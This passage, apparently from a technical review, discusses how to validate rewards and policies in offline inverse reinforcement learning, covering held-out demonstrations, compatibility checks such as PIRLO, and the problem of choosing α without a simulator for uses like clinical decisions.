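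Holding back some expert data gives a more independent test. One could train on nine demonstrations and measure how well the policy predicts the actions in the tenth. This hardly works with a single trajectory, because the walker's successive states are only 0.008 seconds apart, so a held-out step is almost identical to its neighbours. The test also checks the policy only in states the expert reached, so it can't detect a failure to recover from a stumble if the expert never stumbled.

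The compatibility measure could help reject bad rewards. Estimating the expert's return under more candidate rewards takes few extra demonstrations. By a 2025 bound from Lazzati and colleagues, checking 100 candidates at 95 per cent confidence takes about twice as many demonstrations as checking one. The best possible return is harder to estimate offline because it depends on what unrecorded actions would do, so they calculate a best case and a worst case. Their offline algorithm works for finitely many states and actions, and they leave larger problems to future work.

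Their 2024 paper describes a similar check, PIRLO, which sorts candidate rewards into those that almost certainly fit the expert, those that almost certainly do not, and those for which the data are inconclusive. They tested it on highway driving data with an interpretable reward. Such a check can reject a reward that contradicts the expert, but it doesn't show which value of α will turn an acceptable reward into a good policy.

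Li and colleagues evaluated RGM only in simulation. Zeng and colleagues mention clinical decisions and autonomous driving as possible uses of Offline ML-IRL, but their experiments also use simulated robots. Researchers can run a finished policy in a simulator and measure its true return, so they can detect a poor choice of α immediately. A hospital working from its records would need some other way to compare policies before using one on patients.
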